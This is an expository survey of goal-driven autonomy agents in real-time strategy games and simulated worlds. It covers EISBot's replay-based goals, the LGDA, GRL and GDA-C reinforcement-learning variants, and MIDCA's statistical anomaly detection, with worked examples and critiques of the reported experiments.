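1. Describe the state of the game as a list of numbers, for instance how many units and buildings of each type a player has produced. Do the same for every moment in the library of replays.
2. Find the recorded state q that is closest to the present state s.
3. Look up the state q′ that the same player had reached n actions later, and subtract q from it. The difference is what the player added in between.
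4. Add this difference to the present state. The result is the goal, g = s + (q′ − q).

In an invented example, the agent has 18 workers, four zealots (which fight hand to hand), no dragoons (which shoot) and two gateways (which train both units). The library contains two candidates from different replays. In the first, the player had 20 workers, four zealots, no dragoons and two gateways. In the second, the player had 14 workers, seven zealots, no dragoons and three gateways. The straight-line distance from the agent's state is 2 for the first candidate and √(4² + 3² + 1²), or about 5.1, for the second, so the agent uses the first. The counts in the table are also invented.

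| | Workers | Zealots | Dragoons | Gateways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent now | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Closest recorded state | 20 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Same replay, 4 actions later | 22 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Goal with n = 4 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Same replay, 10 actions later | 23 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Goal with n = 10 | 21 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The agent adds only the difference between the expert's earlier and later states to its own state, so it makes the same purchases as the expert from its own starting point. If it aimed for the expert's actual later state, it would have to train two additional workers just to make up for its slower start. Adding the difference assumes that the expert's purchases still make sense with a smaller economy, which becomes less plausible the further the agent's state is from the expert's.

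The choice of n determines what kind of goal the method produces. With n = 1, the method copies the expert's next move and hardly involves a goal. With n = 4, the agent learns that it should add dragoons but not that it will soon need more gateways, so it may spend the money they require. With n = 10, the gateways are part of the goal and the agent can save for them. But the expert may have built the last two gateways in response to an attack that the agent's own opponent may never make. A long window therefore captures more of the expert's plan, but also more of the expert's reactions to a different opponent. It also loses the order of events. The goal of five dragoons and four gateways doesn't specify which to build first, so the part of the agent that carries out the goal has to work out the order.

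Many details still depend on people. If the numbers count living units, a lost battle in the replay makes some differences negative, and the agent could adopt the goal of having fewer zealots. Counting everything a player has produced so far avoids this. People also have to choose the features and weights used to measure distance. A building that unlocks cloaked units can mark a completely different strategy, but the simple measure above gives it no more weight than one additional worker. An engineer had to make a similar adjustment in the storm example by lowering the weights of the fishing boats.

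The set of possible goals is very large compared with the four goals and five strategies of 2010. Because the agent adds a difference from a replay to its own state, it may even aim for a combination of units that appears in no replay. But every goal is still a list of counts, and somebody chose what to count. If the features leave out positions, the agent can't learn the goal of holding a particular bridge, however many replays it has. Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila complain that earlier GDA agents in strategy games had to use very compact descriptions of the state, and a list of counts is a clear example.

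The planner also limits which goals the agent can use. The 2010 version of EISBot lacked behaviours for some of the game's technology and could not use transport ships. If a replay contains units that the agent has no behaviour to produce, the agent cannot use the resulting goal, just as ARTUE could not use a goal that had no task in SHOP2.

### One library for both players

*Learning from Demonstration for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Weber, Mateas and Jhala, 2012) uses this method to replace the hand-written knowledge in the rest of the loop. The agent learns its expectations, explanations and goals from expert demonstrations, using case-based reasoning and intent recognition (inferring someone's goal from their actions). Its knowledge consists of the replays and a way to search them, so there is no training in the usual sense.

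The agent can use the same library for both itself and its opponent, because a replay records what a player did next and that player can be a model for either one. The agent can apply the calculation to its own state to get the state it should reach if things go to plan, or to the opponent's state to forecast what the opponent will have.

Suppose, again with invented counts, that a Terran opponent has eight marines, one factory and no tanks. The closest recorded player had nine marines, one factory and no tanks, and six actions later had ten marines, two factories and four tanks. The agent adds this increase of one marine, one factory and four tanks to the opponent's counts, and predicts that the opponent will soon have nine marines, two factories and four tanks. Seeing four tanks would then match the prediction, whereas the detectors of 2010 would have reported the first tank as a new type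 of unit. If a scout instead finds no tanks and two buildings that make aircraft, the agent has a discrepancy.

For an explanation, the agent searches the library again with what it now knows about the opponent, finds players who put up the same buildings, and predicts that the opponent will go on to make aircraft. This prediction is the explanation. The agent's next goal should take it into account, which here means making more dragoons, since zealots cannot attack aircraft. If each case describes both armies, the agent can also get such a goal from the library by finding a player who faced a similar threat and copying what that player added.

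The accuracy of the agent's forecasts depends on its scouting. A case made from a replay can contain everything a player owned, but during a match the agent counts only the enemy units it has seen. If the opponent has eight marines and the agent has seen three, the closest case may come from a much earlier stage of a replay, and the agent will predict a small army when a large one is coming. Weber built another component of EISBot, tuned on replays, that tracks enemy units after they move out of sight. It helps only with units the agent has already seen.

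### Explaining by looking forward

ARTUE's explanations were causes, such as a storm that would explain why a ship was late. In the 2012 version of EISBot, an explanation is a prediction of what the opponent will do, and the agent can make this prediction without a model that links hidden causes to visible effects.

This substitution is reasonable in a two-player game because the hidden cause that matters most is usually the opponent's plan, which also determines the opponent's next moves. An agent that knows aircraft are coming can prepare for them without knowing why the opponent chose aircraft. The agent can also check its predictions. It will see within a few minutes whether the aircraft appear, whereas ARTUE might never find out whether there had really been a storm.

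The substitution works less well when the opponent did not cause the surprise. If EISBot's attack failed on Andromeda because its units got stuck on a ramp, the agent would have fewer units than it expected, but it could explain this discrepancy only in terms of the opponent's future army. It might then switch to a new strategy and send the new units up the same ramp. To fix the problem, it would need to be able to hypothesize that its own movement was at fault.

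The same forecast can also fit causes that call for different responses. An opponent that has stopped producing units may be saving for an expensive technology, in which case the agent should prepare, or it may have lost most of its workers, in which case the agent should attack at once. The replays help only if the recorded features distinguish the two situations. In the ship example, a forecast that the ship will arrive even later is correct for both a storm and a failing engine, so it does not help the agent choose between shelter and a tow.

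When it builds the library, the method also makes the doubtful assumption that players wanted the states they reached. This often holds for what experts build, because they usually spend their resources deliberately. It fails when an opponent forces them to react. A player who loses a base and builds defensive towers in a panic was not planning those towers ten actions earlier. Some deliberate choices are also mistakes. *On-Line Case-Based Planning* (2010), which applies cases to strategy games in a different way, notes that a player may carry out hundreds of actions in a game and that it is hard to tell the correct ones from the incorrect. It calls this the blame assignment problem. Using only the winners' side of each replay would remove some bad examples, but winners make mistakes as well.

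### What the higher win rate is evidence for

Weber and colleagues report that integrating GDA into their agent greatly improved its win rate. The 2010 experiments could not show whether GDA helped, because they included no comparison with an agent that lacked it. The finding agrees with the results for ARTUE and for the case-based agent of Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, both of which beat agents that could only replan.

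This result is evidence for the GDA loop more than for replays as a source of knowledge. An agent that watches its opponent and changes its strategy may beat one that does neither, even if its rules are mediocre. To test whether the replays supplied better knowledge than the hand-written lists of 2010, one could run the same agent with each against the same opponents. Weber and colleagues claim only that learning reduces the engineering needed to build a GDA agent. This is plausible, since nobody has to write a rule for lurker eggs, but people still choose the features, the distance measure, n and the replays, and write the behaviours that carry out the goals.

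GDA also controlled only part of the agent. The designers had divided EISBot into managers, each responsible for one area of play. They took this structure from *An Integrated Agent for Playing Real-Time Strategy Games*, in which McCoy and Mateas based it on the areas of competence they saw in expert human play. In 2010, the hand-written rules set goals for three of these areas: strategy, the economy, and the decision to attack or retreat. The project page for EISBot describes the 2012 system as using GDA to select and monitor strategies, which mainly means deciding what to produce. The learned knowledge therefore seems to have covered a narrower range of decisions than the rules it replaced. Production probably came first because replays clearly show what a player built, such as four tanks, while a retreat is harder to recognise in a list of counts.

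Weber's dissertation, *Integrating Learning in a Multi-Scale Agent* (2012), rates the finished EISBot as a competitive amateur against human players. That rating covers the whole agent, including the component that tracks enemy units, the machine learning that anticipates the opponent and all the hand-written behaviours, so it doesn't show how good the learned goals are by themselves. A bad result wouldn't show that either, because an army with exactly the right units still loses if it can't get through a narrow pass.

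### When no expert has been there

A nearest-neighbour search always returns a closest case, even if the library contains nothing like the present situation. The agent still gets a difference and a goal, and all three look the same as they do when the match is good. T-ARTUE asked an expert when the match was poor. An agent has nobody to ask during a StarCraft game, so when the distance is large it could at most trust the goal less, and it would then need another way to choose.

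Such situations are common for a player who is weaker than the experts it imitates. Suppose that twelve minutes into a game, a raid has left the agent with 15 workers and three dragoons. Strong players seldom have so little this late, but nearly all of them have similar forces in the opening, when no enemy is near. If the features do not include time or the opponent's army, the closest cases come from those openings, so the agent chooses to expand. It spends its remaining money on a new base while the raiders are still in the old one. Its position becomes worse and even less like anything in the replays, so its next goal is likely to be worse too. Adding more features makes the mismatch visible but doesn't supply the missing examples. Replays of strong players recovering from disasters would help, if there are enough of them.

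Opponents can also create situations that the library doesn't cover. In the 2010 tests, the game's built-in opponent attacked in waves and never retreated, which few good human players would do. An agent that learns from matches between people may expect such an attacker to pull back when it is losing. The easiest way to beat this opponent is to build strong defences, survive the first wave and use the economic lead that follows. The agent may never learn this strategy, because experts who play against other experts have little reason to demonstrate it.

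The agent also can't learn whether a goal worked, because none of the four steps above uses the results of its own games. If it loses ten games in a row after adopting the same goal in the same situation, it will still find the same case and adopt that goal again, unless someone adds a replay that matches better. It can discover a strategy that beats the experts only by accident, when it combines their purchases with a state of its own.

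*BeClone*, Jhala's later work with Martin, adds what is missing here, although it learns actions and not goals. It trains agents for strategy games in two phases. The agent first imitates experts, which gives it a reasonable way to play, and then improves through reinforcement learning so that it can adapt to its opponents. Other researchers working on StarCraft kept goals and evolved the goals' priorities over many games. In both approaches, the agent's own results can correct what it learned from people, but it has to lose some games first.

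## Learning from reward which goal to adopt: LGDA, GRL and GDA-C

Jaidee and colleagues introduced LGDA (Learning GDA) in 2011. It uses Q-learning to choose which goal to adopt, learning from the results of its own games, whereas EISBot learned its goals from other players' games. In *Case-Based Learning in Goal-Driven Autonomy Agents for Real-Time Strategy Combat Tasks*, Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha tested the algorithm on battles in Wargus, the game that Dannenhauer and Muñoz-Avila later used for their Watson-inspired selector.

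### Two case bases that fill up during play

People give LGDA a list of goals and, for each goal, a policy that sets the probability of each action in each state. They also give it a model of the possible outcomes of each action, without their probabilities. For example, the model includes the fact that when the agent's archer shoots at a nearby footman, the footman may die, the archer may die, or both may. At first, the agent has no information about which goal suits which situation, or even about what each goal achieves. A person might describe a goal as "divide and conquer", with half the army advancing from the north and half from the south, but for the agent this is only a label attached to a policy.

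During play, the agent builds two case bases. One, the expectations case base, stores the states that have followed each action a in each state s, with an estimated probability for each. When the agent takes a in s and reaches s′, it raises the estimate for s′ and lowers the others. If s′ has never followed a in s before, the agent adds it with a low probability. The agent expects the state with the highest estimate.

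The goal formulation case base stores Q((g,d),g′), the long-run reward the agent can expect from switching to goal g′ when discrepancy d arises under goal g. The agent updates these values with the usual Q-learning rule, treating (g,d) as the state and g′ as the action. The reward is the change in the game score while the agent carries out an action.

In each cycle, the agent draws an action from the policy of its current goal, carries it out, waits a fixed time and compares the new state with its expectation. If they match, it keeps its goal. Otherwise, it looks up (g,d) and picks the next goal by ε-greedy selection.

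Jaidee and colleagues give an example with two types of unit on each side. A state lists how many units of each type the agent has left, followed by the same counts for the enemy. The current state is (2,2,1,2), and the current goal is to attack the enemies with the most hit points first. (Hit points measure how much damage a unit can take before it dies.) The policy produces the action (0,0,0,0), which orders all four of the agent's units to do nothing. The agent then compares what it expected with what it sees:

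| | Own type 1 | Own type 2 | Enemy type 1 | Enemy type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Observed | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Equal? | false | true | false | true |

The discrepancy is d = (false, true, false, true), where true means that the two values are equal. The agent has lost a unit that it expected to keep, and an enemy unit that it expected to die is still alive. The agent expected the enemy unit to die even though its own units did nothing, because the expectations case base records only what followed each order in each state, not why. If an enemy unit has usually died after this order in this state, the agent expects the same again.

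### What the lookup leaves out

The vector d records which counts differ from the expectation, but not by how much or in which direction. If the agent expected (1,2,1,2) and observed (2,2,0,2), it kept a unit it expected to lose and killed an enemy it expected to survive. This outcome is better than expected, but it produces the same d as the worse-than-expected outcome in the table, so the agent would choose its next goal from the same values. Jaidee and colleagues suggest that a later version could also record the degree of difference.

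The lookup also leaves out the state, which T-ARTUE's cases include. An agent that unexpectedly loses a footman therefore chooses its next goal from the same values whether it has one footman left or fifteen.

LGDA also skips explanation, as Jaidee and colleagues acknowledge, and has no goal management. Like the hand-built case-based agent of 2010, it goes straight from the discrepancy to a new goal. This can limit what it learns. In Wargus, a footman may be killed by archers at a distance or by a knight. Suppose that attacking long-range enemies first earns 20 points if archers killed the footman and nothing if a knight did, and that attacking the toughest enemies first earns the reverse. If both causes are equally common and produce the same discrepancy, the values of both goals settle around 10, however long the agent trains. An agent that could tell who killed the footman would choose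 the better goal and earn 20 every time.

Skipping explanation probably hurts performance less in these battles than it would at sea. The agent can see the enemy's units, the maps have no obstacles, and neither side can produce reinforcements, so few causes stay hidden for long. Jaidee and colleagues note that their simple description of the state works surprisingly well under these conditions.

The advantage of leaving so much out is that the agent has few values to learn. With five types of unit on each side, a discrepancy has ten entries, so there are at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different discrepancies. Each can be combined with five current goals and five candidates for the next goal, which gives at most about 25,600 values.

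A Q-learning agent that chooses actions directly needs a value for every combination of state and action. In a battle where each side has four footmen and one unit of each of the other four types, each side can have 5 × 2⁴ = 80 different sets of survivors, so there are 80² = 6,400 states. Each of the agent's eight units can do nothing or attack one of five enemy types, which gives 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, combined actions. The full table would have almost 11 billion entries. With four times as many units of each type, it would have about 10³³, while LGDA's table of goal values would stay the same size. An agent would visit only a tiny part of such a table, but LGDA can apply what it learns in one battle to many others.

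The expectations case base doesn't share this advantage, because it stores a separate list of outcomes for every state and action the agent has tried. The agent also uses only the most likely outcome on each list. Suppose three outcomes of an action have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The agent expects the first, so it will report a discrepancy 60% of the time even if its estimates are perfect and all three outcomes are normal. In a large battle, where ten counts all have to match, it may reconsider its goal most of the time. But an agent that is losing steadily, exactly as it expected to, finds no discrepancy and keeps its goal.

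### The battles in Wargus

LGDA had five goals to choose from. These were all rules about whom to attack first:

| Goal | Policy |
|---|---|
| HiMaxHPTeam | All units attack the enemies with the most hit points first: ballistae (siege weapons), then knights, and so on |
| HiRangeTeam | All units attack the enemies with the longest range first: ballistae, then archers and mages, and so on |
| TypeDescendTeam | All units attack mages, then archers, knights, ballistae and footmen |
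| GoofyTeam | Each type of unit has its own order of targets; archers, for instance, start with knights |
| KamikazeTeam | Each type of unit has its own order of targets, set by another list |

Each of these five goals is a way to fight rather than a situation the agent should bring about, so the agent can't check whether it has achieved a goal. The list of goals is fixed, and Jaidee and colleagues left learning new ones for later work.

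The battles came in two sizes. In the smaller one, each team had eight units: four footmen, an archer, a knight, a mage and a ballista. In the larger one, each team had 32 units in the same proportions. A team scored points for killing enemy units, with the number depending on the type of unit, and lost points when its own units died. It won by reaching 200 points in the smaller battle or 1,000 in the larger one.

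The researchers compared LGDA with two other agents, Retaliate and random GDA. Retaliate, published by Smith and colleagues in 2007, uses Q-learning without goals or expectations. Random GDA works like LGDA but picks its new goal at random after a discrepancy. The researchers trained the learning agents against opponents that followed the five policies in the table. Before and after each round of training, they tested LGDA against Retaliate and random GDA, and discarded anything the agents learned during these test games. Training lasted 40 rounds in the smaller battle and 20 in the larger one, by which time relative performance had stabilised.

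The table shows LGDA's average lead in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Battle | Rival | LGDA's mean lead | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8 | Retaliate | 14.3 ± 10.1 | 4.2 to 24.4 |
| 32 against 32 | Retaliate | 183.8 ± 49.9 | 133.9 to 233.7 |
| 8 against 8 | Random GDA | 17.2 ± 19.1 | −1.9 to 36.3 |
| 32 against 32 | Random GDA | 88.1 ± 110.1 | −22.0 to 198.2 |

LGDA clearly beat Retaliate, leading by about 7% of the points needed to win in the smaller battle and 18% in the larger one. The wider lead there is consistent with Retaliate struggling with the number of states and actions, which grows enormously with army size.

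Both intervals for the comparison with Random GDA include zero, so learning which goal to choose gave no reliable gain. Jaidee and colleagues explain that all five policies are competent, so an agent that picks one at random always gets a competent one.

If they are right, the win over Retaliate is less impressive too. LGDA had five competent policies before its first game, while Retaliate had to learn to fight from scratch. Random GDA, which chose among those policies at random, was not reliably worse than LGDA, so much of LGDA's lead over Retaliate may have come from the policies people gave it. A match between Random GDA and Retaliate would have tested this. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the learned expectations, because Random GDA uses them as well.

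Some evidence suggests that LGDA was learning to choose better goals. It won its last nine games against Random GDA in the smaller battle and its last seven in the larger one. If the two agents were equally good, LGDA would have had a 1 in 512 chance of winning those nine games and a 1 in 128 chance of winning those seven. But the researchers picked out these streaks after seeing the results, so the odds overstate the strength of the evidence. The averages in the table include the early rounds, when LGDA had learned little, so they probably understate its advantage at the end.

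The battles were also a rather easy test of goal selection, because a bad choice did little harm. Learning could help an agent much more if each of its goals were good in some situations and disastrous in others. For example, a ship that chose at random between sheltering and pressing on would sail into half of all storms.

In the paper that introduced LGDA, Jaidee and colleagues claim that it significantly outperforms its ablations on tasks from a complex video game. The Wargus paper uses the same algorithm on a task they consider more complex, where the claim held for only one of the two comparisons.

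### GRL learns how to pursue its goals

GRL also learns the agent's policies. *Learning and Reusing Goal-Specific Policies for Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2012) presents it as the first GDA system to do so. GRL's cases record what the agent expects, which goal to pursue when an expectation fails, and which actions to take for a goal in a given state.

GRL was motivated by the prohibitive number of games that Q-learning alone needs to learn how to win a complex strategy game. GRL stores what the agent learns while pursuing a goal with that goal, so the agent can resume from there when it returns to the goal. In the reported experiments, GRL outperformed a state-of-the-art GDA agent and a reinforcement learning agent in two real-time games. Because GRL learns its policies, this comparison is less open to the objection that people had supplied good ones in advance.

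GRL still played only part of Wargus. Each side started with a fixed number of units and could not construct buildings, so it could not replace its losses. A full game also includes gathering gold and wood, building barracks, training soldiers and researching better weapons, and GRL could not scale to all of this.

### Twelve learners and one goal

*Case-Based Goal-Driven Coordination of Multiple Learning Agents* (Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2013) extended the approach to full games with GDA-C. GDA-C divides the work among twelve Q-learning agents, each controlling one class of unit or building. For example, one agent controls every footman, another every archer, and another every barracks.

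Each learner receives only the features relevant to its class and has its own list of actions. The learner for the barracks chooses what to train next based on how much food is available, which of 18 ranges the amount of gold falls into, and how many footmen, archers, ballistae and knights the army has. The learners for soldiers choose among composite actions such as "attack the enemy's town hall" or "attack all enemy units near our camp". Each of these stands for a series of simpler steps, such as picking a building, walking to it and attacking it.

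This division saves a lot of memory. If there are n classes with t states and m actions each, the separate tables hold n·t·m values. Jaidee and colleagues compare this with n·t·n·m for a single conventional learner, a saving of 1 − 1/n, or 90% for ten classes. The comparison is conservative, because a learner that chose a joint action for all classes in every joint state would need (t·m)ⁿ values. With three classes of ten states and five actions each, the separate tables hold 150 values, compared with 450 for the single learner under the paper's formula and 125,000 for a joint table.

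Jaidee and colleagues argue that if each learner finds the best policy for its class, the twelve policies together are the best for the whole game. This would be true if the right choice for one class did not depend on what the others do, but in Wargus it often does. For example, training knights is a good idea only if the knights then attack sensibly. Because all twelve learn at once, each learner's environment also changes as the others change their behaviour. Q-learning's usual guarantee of converging on the correct values does not apply here, because it assumes that the environment stays the same.

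A shared measure of success and a shared goal help the learners work together. The measure is their side's total hit points minus the enemy's. For each goal, GDA-C stores a complete set of policies, one for each class, and it replaces the whole set when it changes goals. If, under one goal, the barracks learned to train knights while the knights were learning to raid the enemy's peasants, GDA-C restores both policies when it returns to that goal.

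### Where the goals come from

GDA-C takes its goals from the games it plays. When the agent follows a policy, it passes through a sequence of states, called a trajectory. The policy can achieve any state on the trajectory, and GDA-C takes the last one as the policy's goal. It stores the goal and the policy as a pair in a case base called Policies. For example, if the agent follows a policy and ends up with two barracks, nine knights and no archers, that combination becomes a goal, which the agent can pursue with the same policy.

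The goal list can therefore grow without anyone adding to it. EISBot could also form goals that nobody had listed, but it calculated them from what experts had built. GDA-C needs no experts, though it can adopt a state as a goal only after reaching it. As with EISBot, people still choose the features that describe a state, which limits the possible goals.

Reaching a state is also poor evidence that the state is a good goal. If a trajectory ends in defeat, its last state may contain hardly any units. The definition still allows that state to become a goal, so the agent has to learn from reward to avoid it. The policy may also have reached its final state by luck, since the outcome of each fight in Wargus is partly random.

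GDA-C would behave much the same if its goals were numbered rather than described, because it uses a goal only to look up a policy and to look up which goal might come next. It never compares the current state with the goal to measure progress, and it doesn't stop when it reaches the goal. The learners also keep refining a stored policy whenever it is in use. After enough refinement, the policy stored under "nine knights and no archers" might produce an army of archers.

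So GDA-C acquires new goals, but they are closer to names for strategies than to aims that guide a planner. Because every goal comes with a policy from the start, GDA-C avoids the problem ARTUE had with goals that ARTUE's planner could not achieve.

### Two threads

GDA-C runs two processes in parallel. The first, the CLASSQL thread, controls the units. Whenever a unit finishes an action, the thread calculates how the balance of hit points changed during the action, updates the value of that action for the unit's class, and picks the unit's next action. Two footmen under the same policy can act differently because one may get into a fight on the way and some choices are random.

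The GDA thread decides which goal the units should be serving. It repeats these steps until the game ends:

1. Wait for a fixed time, Δ.
2. Calculate the reward, which is how much the balance of hit points between the two sides has changed.
3. If the reward is zero or positive, keep the current goal.
4. If it is negative, work out the discrepancy, update the value of the current goal, choose a new goal by ε-greedy selection and load the policies stored with it.

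GDA-C needs an expectation to find the discrepancy, but it learns less here than LGDA did. It uses a single hand-written rule that no feature should decrease. Each feature is a number that a player would like to increase, such as the number of footmen. If the agent had six footmen and three archers and now has four footmen and five archers, the discrepancy is (true, false), where true means that the number has fallen. In LGDA's vectors, true meant that there was no discrepancy.

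Jaidee and colleagues call these expectations optimistic. They require no learning and no planning model, but they are crude. An agent that expects to gain five archers and gains only one detects no discrepancy. The rule also makes sense only for features that should never go down. Gold in store falls whenever the agent buys something, so the paper's example of a suitable feature is the total gold a player has generated. The researchers plan to return to more general descriptions of the state, like those in their earlier systems.

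GDA-C calculates the discrepancy only after a negative reward, so a broken expectation alone never triggers a change of goal. If the agent sacrifices two footmen to destroy the enemy's town hall, the number of footmen falls but the balance of hit points improves, so the agent keeps its goal.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the agent has 900 hit points and its enemy has 800, and a little later the agent has 1,000 and the enemy has 960. The agent's lead has dropped from 100 to 40, so the reward is −60 and GDA-C looks for a new goal, even though none of the agent's own numbers has fallen and the discrepancy is false throughout. This may be sensible if the enemy really is gaining on it. But an agent that is researching better weapons gains no hit points from them until it fights, so it may abandon a good strategy just before it starts to work.

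Wender and Watson, in *Combining Case-Based Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Unit Selection*, describe CBRetaliate, an earlier system with a similar trigger. It added cases to a Q-learning agent and looked for a better match whenever its opponent was outperforming it. It did significantly better than the plain Q-learning agent when the opponent suddenly changed strategy. Jaidee and colleagues expect a similar benefit from GDA-C, since a policy that works against one strategy may fail against another. They had earlier argued that GDA agents adapt faster than reinforcement learning agents because they represent expectations explicitly, but CBRetaliate's results suggest that detecting poor performance may be enough for an agent to adapt faster.

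GDA-C's trigger makes it update goal values only after a negative reward, so it never records a success. If the values start at zero, as they do in the learners' own tables, they can only go down. A goal that the agent has never tried after a particular discrepancy then has a higher value than any it has tried. This makes the agent work through its list of goals, which is useful early on. But the list keeps growing, and each new goal starts with a higher value than the ones the agent has already tried.

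### GDA-C against its own ablation

Jaidee and colleagues tested what the GDA thread contributes by switching it off. The remaining system, also called CLASSQL, has the same twelve learners and the same reward, but it refines a single set of policies throughout a game.

They used small (32×32 cells), medium (64×64) and large (128×128) maps. Each player started with one worker, one town hall and a gold mine nearby. A forest and walls separated the two players. Without these, the algorithms would have learned to attack at once and end the game before either player had built much. The researchers also swapped the players' sides and races so that neither gave one system an advantage.

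Both systems trained against five scripted opponents. One tried to balance attack, defence and research, one rushed in with cheap soldiers, and one raced to get the strongest units in the game. The other two were the best entries from a classroom tournament. After each round of training (one game against each script), the systems played test games. In the first experiment, each played against the AI that comes with Wargus, which gives an average human player a challenging game. In the second, they played each other. Each result is an average of ten runs.

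| Map | Against the built-in AI | GDA-C against CLASSQL |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Both win more than they lose; GDA-C does better | CLASSQL leads at first; GDA-C overtakes it after about 110 rounds of training |
| Medium | Both win more than they lose; GDA-C does better | Even at first, then GDA-C quickly pulls ahead |
| Large | Both win more than they lose; GDA-C does better | CLASSQL wins |

GDA-C did better in five of the six comparisons, though individual results fluctuated a lot. Even on the medium map, CLASSQL sometimes won a round late in training. On the small map, GDA-C needed about 550 training games, or less than five hours at 31 seconds a game, before it began to outperform CLASSQL.

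GDA-C's slow start may be due to spreading its experience over many sets of policies, while CLASSQL uses all of its games to improve one. GDA-C would then need longer to become good at any of its strategies, but could eventually benefit from having several. This explanation fits the results on the small map but not the medium one, where GDA-C took the lead early.

More training also doesn't seem to help GDA-C beat CLASSQL on the large map. When Jaidee and colleagues continued the experiment there, CLASSQL kept winning. They believe that CLASSQL had found a very good strategy, perhaps the best one for that map, and that GDA-C kept replacing its own policies with others that could not match that strategy. The way GDA-C values its goals could make this worse, because an untried goal will tend to look better than a good one that has had a few setbacks. The researchers suggest that GDA-C should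 turn off its GDA thread at some point and just refine the policies it has, but they don't say how it could recognise when to do so.

GDA-C's loss to CLASSQL on the large map is also hard to reconcile with its better record there against the built-in AI. A likely explanation is that beating the two opponents takes different qualities. The built-in AI may have weaknesses that several of GDA-C's strategies can exploit, so GDA-C only has to find one of those strategies. CLASSQL had practised one strategy throughout its training, and switching between less practised ones did not help GDA-C against it.

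Jaidee and colleagues claim that case-based goal formulation is critical to GDA-C's performance. The experiments support a weaker claim, that it often helps to change policies when the game is going badly. CLASSQL never changes its set of policies, so comparing GDA-C with it can't show whether GDA-C's learned values pick better goals than random choice would. In LGDA's battles, the researchers included an agent that chose its goals at random, and most of the apparent benefit of learning became uncertain. The same test would be more informative for GDA-C, because its stored policies come from both good and bad games of its own, so a random choice could easily be a poor one.

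## Learning goals from anomaly statistics: the burning blocks experiments

GDA-C changes its goal when its side is losing ground, so it needs a score that shows how the game is going. An agent without a score can still notice that the world has started to behave differently. In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) describe an agent that detects such changes statistically and chooses goals with a learned rule, and they compare it with an agent that also looks for causes. The group had reported the same experiment a year earlier in a workshop volume that Aha co-edited.

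Both agents run on MIDCA (Metacognitive, Integrated, Dual-Cycle Architecture), a framework for agents that monitor the world and, eventually, their own reasoning. The experiment used only the part that deals with the world.

### Towers and an arsonist

The agent builds houses in a simulated world of blocks. A house is a tower of three or four blocks with a triangular one as its roof. Three goals recur in a fixed order: put square block C on block A, put triangle D on C, and put D on A. The agent plans with SHOP2, as ARTUE does.

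This world also contains an arsonist, who sets a block on fire with probability 0.4 at every time step until the agent catches him. The agent has a perfect view of the blocks and can't see the arsonist at work, so it learns that a block is burning but not how the fire started.

The agent's building plans make no allowance for fires, but it starts with two actions for dealing with them, one that puts out a burning block and one that apprehends the arsonist. It also starts with a ranking that places fire goals above building goals. It therefore only has to work out which of the available responses to adopt as a goal, and when.

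### Detecting a change with the A-distance

The statistical route starts with a change detector, which *Noting Anomalies in Streams of Symbolic Predicates Using A-Distance* (Cox, Oates and colleagues, 2012) explains in detail. The agent describes the world with statements such as on(C,A), where "on" is the predicate and C and A are its arguments. At each step, the detector counts how many times each predicate holds, ignoring the arguments. In the paper's package delivery example, the counts [3 2 2 1 0] stand for three trucks, two planes, two packages waiting at a post office or airport, one package in a truck and none in a plane. After the truck unloads, the counts become [3 2 3 0 0]. Over time, each position in the list produces its own stream of numbers.

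The A-distance measures how much such a stream has changed. It compares a baseline window, which holds the first n observations, with a sliding window, which holds the latest n. People divide the range of possible values into intervals. For each interval A, P(A) is the probability that a value from the baseline falls in it, and P′(A) is the same probability for recent values. The distance is the largest change in any interval:

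d(P, P′) = max |P(A) − P′(A)|.

Some definitions double this number, which only changes the scale. The agent reports an anomaly when the distance for any predicate exceeds a threshold. (The papers call the threshold ε, but it has nothing to do with ε-greedy selection.)

As an invented example, suppose each window holds 50 steps. No block burned during the baseline, but at least one block was burning in 30 of the latest 50 steps. For the interval "one or more burning blocks", P is 0 and P′ is 0.6, so the distance is at least 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would report an anomaly.

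The only expectation here is that the stream will keep its old distribution. Nobody has to write it down, and it requires no planning model. But the detector needs a normal baseline. If blocks were already burning at the same rate during the first 50 steps, it would treat fires as normal. It also misses any change that doesn't affect the counts. Cox and colleagues give the example of planes that go unloaded at one particular airport.

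The researchers tested the detector on sequences of plans from the delivery domain and from an ordinary blocks world without fires. In one stretch of each sequence, they mixed in plans made without one of the usual actions, such as unloading an airplane, which a dockworkers' strike might prevent. The detector found strong anomalies with nearly 100% accuracy, though the researchers counted a report anywhere within the altered stretch as correct. A low threshold caught fainter anomalies but raised more false alarms. The best threshold was about 0.1 higher for blocks than for deliveries, so someone has to tune it for each domain.

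Detecting a change also does not identify its cause. When the researchers removed the action for unloading planes, the count of packages inside planes changed most often, as it should have. But the count of packages inside trucks also changed, although nothing was wrong with the trucks.

### Grouping anomalies with growing neural gas

In *Symbolic Anomaly Detection and Assessment Using Growing Neural Gas*, Paisner, Perlis and Cox add a step that sorts anomalies by type and severity. Growing neural gas is a clustering algorithm that represents data by points called nodes and adds nodes as new kinds of data arrive. Each input here is a list of A-distances, one per predicate, so a cluster groups similar anomalies rather than similar states of the world.

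For each new list a, the algorithm finds the nearest node w. If that node is too far away, it creates a new node at a. Otherwise it moves the node a little closer:

w ← w + η(a − w),

where η is the learning rate. It deletes nodes that have had no nearby data for a long time.

An invented example has two predicates, one for planes and one for trucks, and a node at (0.40, 0.05). The next list is (0.50, 0.05), so with η = 0.1 the node moves to (0.41, 0.05). The list after that, (0.05, 0.45), is about 0.54 away from the node. If the maximum distance is 0.2, the algorithm creates a new node at (0.05, 0.45). The agent now has one prototype for trouble with planes and another for trouble with trucks. A node's distance from the origin measures the severity of the anomaly.

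The original algorithm adds nodes at fixed intervals, mostly where data are dense, and lets each node pull on its neighbours. A brief anomaly produces few data points, so such a network would represent it slowly and soon forget it. The researchers therefore made distance the criterion for adding a node and removed the pull between neighbours.

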